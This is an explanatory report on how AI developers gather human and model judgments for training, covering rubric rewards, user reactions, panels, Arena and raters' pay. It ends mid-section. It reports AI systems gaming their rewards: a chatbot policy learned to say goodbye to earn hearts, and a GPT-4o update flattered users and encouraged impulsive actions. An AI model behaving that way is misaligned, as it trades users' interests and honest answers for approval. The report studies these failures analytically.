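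With the weighted sum, an answer can also make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. The full bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion gets 4.3 / 5.3 ≈ 0.81.

Yu and colleagues prevent this by setting the reward to 0 if an answer clearly fails any essential criterion. For criteria that a program can check, a model copies the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. On questions about images, policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies trained with ordinary verifiable rewards. But if every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, they all get 0 and the policy learns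 nothing from that prompt.

A rubric written before training can also miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. Someone has to read the newer answers, work out why a bad one scored well, and add or rewrite a criterion. For a medical rubric, that person has to be able to recognise a wrong dose. Comparing whole answers without the rubric can show where to look for these faults, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

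## When do developers still need the opinions of ordinary people?

Developers still need the opinions of ordinary people when the opinion itself is what they want to know, such as whether an answer about antibiotics seems cold. A model can predict such opinions, but developers can check the predictions only by asking people. A rater with no medical training can only guess whether the same answer is correct, and a model can often guess better. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, an AI rater was right more often than a majority vote of several people.

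Many comparisons mix personal preference with factual judgment. For example, a user who prefers an answer that agrees with their false belief shows what they like and also gets a fact wrong.

### Feedback from users

Chatbot users now provide much of the evidence about what people want, for free. They tap a thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick one of two answers shown side by side. Developers can also look at whether users continue the conversation or come back the next day.

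*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear and they correlate with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher.

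A heart applies to a single answer, so there is no rejected answer to compare it with. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They used this model to train a Llama 3 policy, along with two reward models for helpfulness and safety that had been trained on annotators' comparisons. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version of the policy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

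| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The trained policies' replies were more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight therefore learned to produce goodbyes, sometimes on every turn. Users also seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the developer needs a separate safety reward.

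The heart model was more dependable for testing chatbots than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. A developer with enough reactions can therefore use a model to predict how users will react to the next version, at least until the developer starts training the policy against those predictions.

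### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not show that they were the only cause.

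OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

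The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI's usual metrics for such trials include thumbs up and thumbs down, so a policy trained to earn approval would probably do well. Overtraining can go unnoticed for the same reason when one judge model both labels the training data and grades the result.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. But OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the release, when it concluded that something was wrong. People's opinion of a model after several days can differ from their opinion of one pleasant message. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

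### Panels chosen to represent a population

People who tap a heart are a small, self-selected group of a product's existing users. A developer that wants to know what a whole country prefers has to choose whom to ask and usually has to pay them. Screening people for agreement with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would be a mistake here because it would remove the disagreement a panel is supposed to measure.

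For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. In late 2023, participants talked to 21 models about topics of their choice, many of them controversial, and scored the answers without guidelines on what made an answer good.

The ranking of the models depended on who gave the scores. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among African participants. Some of this may be chance, since random groups of 100 people also produced different rankings. In the US sample, even the most popular of four models was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if choices were random. Picking a model based on the scores of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the US population as a whole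 well, but it left non-white participants worse off than using the scores of a representative group of 100.

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and most of its answers came from models with similar habits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) showed why the second limitation matters. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the researchers, most of them at Meta, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to each everyday prompt, and some of the answers expressed opposite values. In the paper's example, a user struggling with a loss might want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one about how healing takes time.

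People within every country differed widely in their choices. The researchers tested 21 models, which mostly gave secular answers that emphasised individual self-expression. In English, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If all four answers are secular, a religious participant can't choose anything else, and hiring more participants won't help.

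A short instruction to write four answers that represent diverse values raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Policies trained on the more varied answers learned to express whichever values the researchers chose, while policies trained on ordinary answers barely changed. A GPT-4o judge chose among the answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that the range of answers matters but not what people thought of the new policies.

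Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can tell an even split from a near-unanimous choice, which is impossible with one rater per prompt.

Panels can also help a developer revise its written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

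Participants never judged the document itself, so the 80% doesn't mean that they endorsed four fifths of its rules. They all had to read English, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the rules had also learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others without asking participants whether the proposals reflected their views. Reading the explanations was still useful, because a researcher inferred from them that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point that an automated analysis missed.

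A representative panel doesn't guarantee settled opinions, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they checked PRISM for consistency.

### Public voting arenas

Unpaid visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, vote for one of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, AI companies and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users, and revenue has reached an annual rate of $100 million.

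Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the leading models' scores are now very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the mid-November 2026 ranking, first place had 1,527 points, seventh had 1,503 and tenth had 1,501. With these scores, the seventh-place model would win about 50.3% of votes against the tenth, and the first-place model would win about 54%.

The main criticism is that companies can select and train models to suit the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, nearly the gap between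 first and seventh place in November 2026.

Private testing also gives companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. In their experiment, a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they raised the share of Arena data in its training mix from zero to 70%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

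Arena replied that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Its rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow this. Arena also shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests. It now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. New votes should correct for most of the luck in the preliminary score, but they don't remove the advantage of training a model to please Arena's voters.

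Those voters don't represent any particular population. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's public data don't identify them and that one person may have voted many times. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top of the ranking. The votes are also weak evidence of accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises research suggesting that votes reward answers that seem helpful and put little pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Arena's voters favoured agreement with false claims about personal matters.

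### Can a model stand in for the panel?

Panels cost money and take time, so researchers have tried simulating them. In silicon sampling, a language model receives a description of a person, such as a woman in her thirties who lives in the US, and answers a survey as that person might. Most tests so far use ordinary survey questions rather than choices between chatbot answers, but simulating a panel of chatbot users would also require the model to answer as different people might.

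*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reviews some encouraging results. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects in 70 experiments had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects. In another study, models that had read a two-hour interview with a person predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person repeated them later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the models get 68% right. But finding and interviewing the people first uses up much of the saving from using a model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also simulated particular people, and the simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones.

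A simulation can match the overall result for every question and still contain the wrong people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real respondents to two US surveys were from the most similar simulated ones. They used this ratio:

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

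Each distance is the 95th percentile, so the ratio reflects the people whose matches are least similar. A second sample of real people would score about 1. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real results, without trying to make one person's answers fit together, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the smaller models in the main test. But no language model beat a simple statistical model of how answers go together, which scored 1.04 and 1.09.

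The statistical methods had an advantage because they used the real respondents' answers, so a developer without a survey couldn't use these methods. The errors may not matter much if the developer is choosing one default that suits most people, but they matter more if the developer wants to know which minorities a default would fail.

Simulations may also rely on a country's reputation. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two small language models with survey results from 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only age, birth year and gender, the simulated country averages had almost no relationship to the real ones. Naming the country raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results. With every prompt, the models were nearly useless at predicting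 individual answers. Averaging the real results from neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than any version of the simulation. Both models are small and old, so larger, newer ones may do better.

Accuracy also varies between groups within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Simulations can distort differences between groups too. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), GPT-3.5 exaggerated political and racial hostility in the US about sevenfold in an earlier experiment.

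Opinions are also harder to simulate in smaller languages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents in Lithuanian, warns that even human answers to a translated survey may not be comparable with answers to the original. Using a model trained mostly on English text to answer in Lithuanian adds a second risk of mismatch.

A developer can't measure these errors without some real answers from the group. A small sample may be enough to estimate the average error, as with a gold set for a judge model, but groups with little text online may also have few existing surveys to check against. If so, the developer has to recruit members of the group. They need to read the language well, which can itself be a paid skill, but they don't need a profession or a degree to say which answer they prefer.

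## What has happened to raters' jobs and pay?

Models, programs and unpaid users now supply many of the judgments that raters used to be paid to make. In August and September 2025, two companies together dismissed at least 700 raters and other data workers. That November, a third company ended a project that had employed about 5,000 people, then offered them nearly the same work for 24% less per hour. But the companies that recruit raters for AI developers grew very quickly in 2026, and some advertised pay of hundreds of dollars an hour for experts.

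Developers and their contractors publish few figures on this work. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who interviewed workers or obtained emails and financial documents.

### xAI's generalists and specialists

Elon Musk's company xAI directly employed about 1,500 people to label data and train its chatbot, Grok, whereas its rivals mostly use contractors from other firms. On the evening of Friday, September 12, 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of these workers, whom it called AI tutors, by email. xAI told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions" and was looking for specialists in fields such as science, technology and finance. They lost access to the company's systems at once, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* summarises Business Insider's original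 report.

The night before, xAI had asked the team to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine by Friday morning. Just over 200 people reportedly finished them. If that count is roughly complete, most of the about 1,000 people who kept their jobs hadn't finished the tests, so xAI can't have decided most cases by the results.

xAI's generalists did more than rate answers. They also annotated videos and wrote assignments. The team had grown by about 700 people since February, so the cut reversed most of that year's hiring.

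The next day, xAI announced that it would "immediately" expand its team of specialists tenfold. The company pointed to this announcement when Reuters asked about the dismissals, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. xAI did not say how many specialists it already had, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept the promise.

In March 2026 xAI was advertising for specialists, including bankers, traders and credit analysts, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes. On June 3, Bloomberg reported that xAI had paused hiring specialists (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources did not expect the pause to be permanent. They blamed a human resources department that could not keep up with applications, according to Bhowmik (2026),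 in *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'*. The pause is therefore poor evidence that xAI had stopped needing experts. Less than a week later, an internal note described in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) announced a new head for the Grok training team, which still included hundreds of experts.

### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

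GlobalLogic's raters test and rewrite answers from Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 of these contract workers had lost their jobs without warning in August. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, got the news by email on August 15. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that when he asked for a reason, he heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project".

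Many of the dismissed raters had advanced degrees, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Google's "super rater" programme had begun in 2023 with writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees in particular fields, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters. Expertise therefore didn't reliably protect raters from dismissal.

Wired saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over the rating. The documents support the workers' fear that they were training their own replacement, but they don't prove that the system was already doing the work of these 200 people in August.

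But many of the workers thought GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. The dispute went back to at least February 2025, when a team leader named Levario said that GlobalLogic had restricted discussion on its internal social channels after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. He also said that managers had deleted posts about working conditions (Fortune, 2025). By September, at least two workers had filed complaints of retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases.

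The timing makes retaliation plausible. Stronger evidence would be a comparison showing that GlobalLogic dismissed organisers at a higher rate than other raters doing similar work, but nobody has published one. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions.

### What generalists and experts earn

The lowest pay figures in the recent evidence come from workers themselves. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. In the survey, which also found a widespread lack of training, median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

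Unpaid waiting lowers raters' real hourly pay. Of those surveyed, 26% spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $435 in 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters offered attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Typical rates are much lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertised rates from the platforms' public job boards, compared law listings on 11 platforms in early December. The median was $141 an hour on the best-paying platform and $20 on the lowest-paying.

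Generalist work hasn't disappeared either. In November 2026 the science writer John Horgan received a recruiting email from Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of training data, and published it. It offered "generalists" $40–$70 an hour to write prompts and grade answers. The job required careful reading, sound judgment and clear writing, but no particular credential (Horgan, 2026, *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*).

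| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data work of various kinds | $15 | Median reported by workers | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Super rater for Google, through a subcontractor | $18–$22 | Reported by a worker, 2025 | Goreja |
| Super rater for Google, hired by GlobalLogic | $28–$32 | Reported by a worker, 2025 | Goreja |
| Generalist at Mercor | $40–$70 | Recruiting email, November 2026 | Horgan |
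| AI tutor at xAI | $45–$100 | Company website, September 2025 | Entrepreneur |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 | Median advertised, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Attorney | $400 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |

The table shows advertised rates, not earnings. An applicant may get only a few hours of the advertised work, or none. According to the email to Horgan, joining Mercor's pool did not guarantee immediate work. AITraining.jobs is a job board, so it benefits when such work looks attractive.

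Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the expertise. For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median was $114 an hour at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible, which is less than Mercor offered generalists. For medicine and nursing, it was $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible, though the platforms' recruiting in different countries may explain part of that gap. The two groups of super raters were paid different rates for the same job, according to the worker who reported those rates.

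### The same work for less

In late 2025, about 5,000 people were working through Mercor on Musen, a project for Meta. One of them, a graphic designer in her 50s, collected Instagram videos and tagged their contents for $21 an hour. Mercor had told workers that the project would last at least until the end of the year, but ended it in early November because of "scope changes". It then invited them to join a project called Nova, which paid $16 an hour for exactly the same work, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine.

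Wilkins writes in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* that the offer email justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. To earn as much as before, a worker needed about 1.31 times as many hours (21 / 16), so someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 on Nova. Business Insider covered the change when it happened, and one worker told the publication that people had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to.

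Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in the industry, and nearly all of them said that as projects went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. A former journalist he calls Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, which involved writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find prompts that the model would fail on. She got no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less.

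Workers who couldn't keep up lost their place on the project. Mercor required workers to install Insightful, software that tracked their activity to the second and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. One worker, a television producer, started switching it off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he exceeded the target time. On some projects, managers announced new tasks in a group chat at short notice, sometimes in the evening, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out.

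This pressure can also make the data worse. One retail expert had eight hours to write each difficult prompt, then five, then three and a half. After the last cut, she turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots to write prompts that would defeat a model, although data companies forbid this. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had time estimates for their tasks felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

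Neither source shows how common such conditions are. Workers with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a journalist or fill in a union's survey. Some people do well, such as a playwright Dzieza met who made $10,000 a month, as quoted by Longreads. However, the change from $21 to $16 applied to thousands of people, so it doesn't depend on who agreed to an interview.

### Where the money goes

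Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that money came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

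These gross figures count everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors. Contractors receive about two thirds of the total, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026) of The Information's report. That would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026.

By the summer, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article from The New York Times. The two accounts roughly agree, since Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. If the 30,000 are the people who work in a typical week, as Mercor's figures suggest, they average a little over $900 a week. That average covers both lawyers and people who tag videos, so it is a poor guide to what either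 group earns.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The most contractors could receive from each dollar of revenue would therefore fall from 67 cents to 44. Mercor could raise its margin by lowering hourly rates, but also by selling the same data to several customers or earning more from software. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Contractors' total pay could still rise if revenue grows enough. At 44 cents per dollar, Mercor would need about $3 billion in annual revenue to pay them as much as it did at June's rate.

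Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice as much as in October 2025. Some of the $750 million it raised went to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor hasn't disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

When announcing the deal, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody wrote that the company spends three times as much on inference, or running AI models, as on employee salaries (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Those salaries don't include payments to contractors, so the comparison doesn't mean that Mercor spends more on AI than on human raters.

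Foody also says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. If about 30,000 work in a given week, that is about 0.6% of the network. Having so many people waiting for work helps explain how Mercor can lower its rates and still fill a project.

Mercor's rivals are growing too. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. In 2026, its gross revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January, The Information reported, citing two people who knew the company's finances.

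### Why did raters lose work?

Automation, cost cutting, lost contracts and changing needs could each explain some of these events. The cause matters to raters because a rater replaced by a model needs a new skill, while one whose employer lost a contract may find the same work elsewhere.

The evidence is clearest for cost cutting. Mercor would have had no reason to offer thousands of people the Musen tagging job at a lower rate the same month if a model had taken it over. GlobalLogic's use of cheaper subcontractors for the same work also fits, although it had turned to them to keep up with hiring rather than to replace existing staff. Managers at data companies told Dzieza that pay is also under pressure because suppliers compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from the half a dozen or so AI developers that buy this data in bulk. Suppliers often attract workers by treating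 them well, then let conditions get worse.

For xAI, changing needs are the best-supported explanation. The company was still recruiting finance specialists six months later, which suggests that its change of strategy wasn't just a cost cut under another name. Automation is still possible, because xAI would also have needed fewer generalists and more specialists if a judge model had started to handle the simpler tasks, and it could have sent the same email. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the generalists' tasks were still being done, and who or what was doing them.

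The GlobalLogic documents are the most direct evidence of automation in any of these cases. Records of how many ratings came from people and how many from the automatic system, before and after August 2025, would show whether the system replaced the dismissed raters. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 show that a developer can train a model with few or no new human comparisons, but neither model's developer is known to have dismissed raters as a result. In the union survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, but that belief doesn't show whether AI replaced them.

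Contracts can also move between suppliers for reasons unrelated to AI judges. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which had supplied raters to OpenAI for InstructGPT, and some of Scale's other customers reportedly left. Mercor's annual revenue rate rose from $100 million in March to over $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests this may be partly because it gained some of those customers. A rater's move from Scale to Mercor would count as a job lost at one company and gained at the other. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. At GlobalLogic, "ramp-down" could mean that Google was buying less work, buying it from someone else or automating it.

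No public figure shows how much generalist work AI developers buy in total, or whether the amount is falling. Mercor's revenue figures don't separate experts from generalists. The known dismissals at xAI and GlobalLogic add up to around 700 people, while Musen alone employed about seven times as many, mostly on a task that needed no special training. A worker who started on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2008 wrote about its closure in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, but the closure is hard to interpret because some customers could move to other platforms, such as Prolific. Generalist work may have shrunk, moved to cheaper suppliers, or grown more slowly than expert work.

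Companies that sell expert data benefit from the belief that generalist work is disappearing, because it gives customers a reason to pay for lawyers and doctors. Foody argued in a November 10 announcement that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Horgan published Mercor's invitation to generalists 20 days later.

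## Which human skills are still worth paying for?

A label from a person is worth buying when the errors it prevents would cost the developer more than the label's extra price:

(judge's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > person's price − judge's price

In a hypothetical case, a judge model is wrong 20% of the time and costs $0.02 per label, while an expert is wrong 8% of the time and costs $25. The expert prevents an average of 0.12 errors per label for an extra $24.98, so the expert is worth paying for only if avoiding one error is worth more than about $208 (24.98 / 0.12).

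Expert work is easier to justify when the developer reuses it. A mistake in a prompt's rubric can distort the reward for every answer to that prompt, and mistakes in a gold set can distort a model's whole score. By contrast, one wrong preference comparison among thousands rarely does much harm, because a reward model averages out scattered mistakes.

Replacing this judge with a rater who is wrong 28% of the time would make the labels worse, even if the rater worked for free. Such raters can still help if their mistakes are independent of the judge's and of each other's. A majority vote of the judge and two of them would be right 84% of the time. Alternatively, one rater could label every pair, and an expert could label only the pairs on which the rater and the judge disagree. They would disagree on 37% of pairs, and the judge would be wrong on 39% of those. If the rater costs $0.30 per label,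 preventing an error then costs about $83 instead of $208. This assumes, optimistically, that the expert is as accurate on disputed pairs as on the rest.

The case for paying experts also depends on their doing the work themselves. If they hand it to a chatbot, as the contractors in Cox's report on OpenAI did, the developer pays expert rates for work that contains the chatbot's errors.

### Knowledge of a field

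Some of the professionals in Dzieza's investigation are paid to write examples of good work for a model. An example may be a "golden output", the ideal answer to a request, or a "reasoning trace", which explains every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Other professionals grade the model's answers. Researchers have measured how closely a judge model can match an expert, at least for grading.

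In an early test, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, with and without being told to act as an expert. The experts objected to false or risky advice, such as an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the instructions.

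*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer automated grader on longer work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, financial forecasts and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation saw a request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by a model and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI built the automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate these experts.

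| Field | Judge model's instructions | Agreement between judge and experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics, 2024 | Ordinary | 64% | 75% |
| Dietetics, 2024 | Act as an expert | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health, 2024 | Ordinary | 60% | 72% |
| Mental health, 2024 | Act as an expert | 64% | 72% |
| 44 occupations, 2025 | Imitate expert graders | 66% | 71% |

The 2024 figures are old and imprecise. Each field had only 25 requests, so one request can change a field's figure by 4 percentage points, as much as the entire gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert.

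The buying rule needs error rates, and these studies report agreement. A rough conversion is possible if every comparison has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes. Two experts who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The automated grader agrees with these experts 66% of the time, which implies that it is right about 75% of the time. The 5-point gap in agreement is therefore a gap of nearly 8 points in accuracy. If an hour of expert grading costs $100, another invented figure, the expert is a better value than the automated grader when avoiding an error is worth more than about $1,300.

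Very few training labels are worth that much, and current judge models are probably better than one based on GPT-5. HealthBench offers stronger evidence against relying on experts for grading. On its medical conversations, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. But the task was narrower, because the physicians and the model only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, while GDPval's graders had to decide for themselves what mattered. A model can apparently do much of the grading once an expert has written the criteria.

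### Turning tacit standards into criteria

Professionals often recognise good work without being able to say exactly why. AI companies now pay them to work out the reasons and write them down as rubrics. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text.

Vanguard's rubric for rewritten search queries came from experts' explanations of their grades. Before training, Bansal and colleagues compared the judge model's scores with held-out expert labels and checked that the model ranked good rewrites above mere copies of the question.

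Combining this rubric with an automatic search measure gave the policy much more to learn from. When the policy wrote eight versions of a query, a pass-or-fail reward distinguished between them 6.5% of the time, while the combined reward did so 44% of the time.

*RubricBench* showed that models still miss criteria that people consider important. But in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, a model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as human ones, so the expert's contribution can shrink to one good answer per prompt.

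Training can also require little expert work. Vanguard needed only about 100 graded examples for an entire training run. If each took ten minutes to grade, which is a guess, the grading would have taken about 17 hours.

### Finding requests that models fail

A developer learns little from a task its model already does well. Mercor therefore asks some workers for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. According to Dzieza, models can solve advanced physics problems and then recommend changing between train lines that don't connect. Finding such failures takes knowledge of a field, familiarity with how models behave, and patience. One retail expert looked for them by requesting inventory dashboards.

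The skill of finding questions that models can't answer loses value as models improve. Dzieza describes a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year when, in late 2025, he began to struggle to stump the models. Even if he asked about an obscure theory or an Indigenous language, they found the right papers. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Everyone else had the same problem, and the project ended.

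A developer will stop paying for rubrics when a new failure costs more to find than it is worth, even if many failures remain. Suppose the linguist earned $1,500 a week. Each rubric cost the developer between $375 and $500 when the linguist wrote three or four a week, and $1,500 when the linguist wrote only one.

### Building realistic work scenarios

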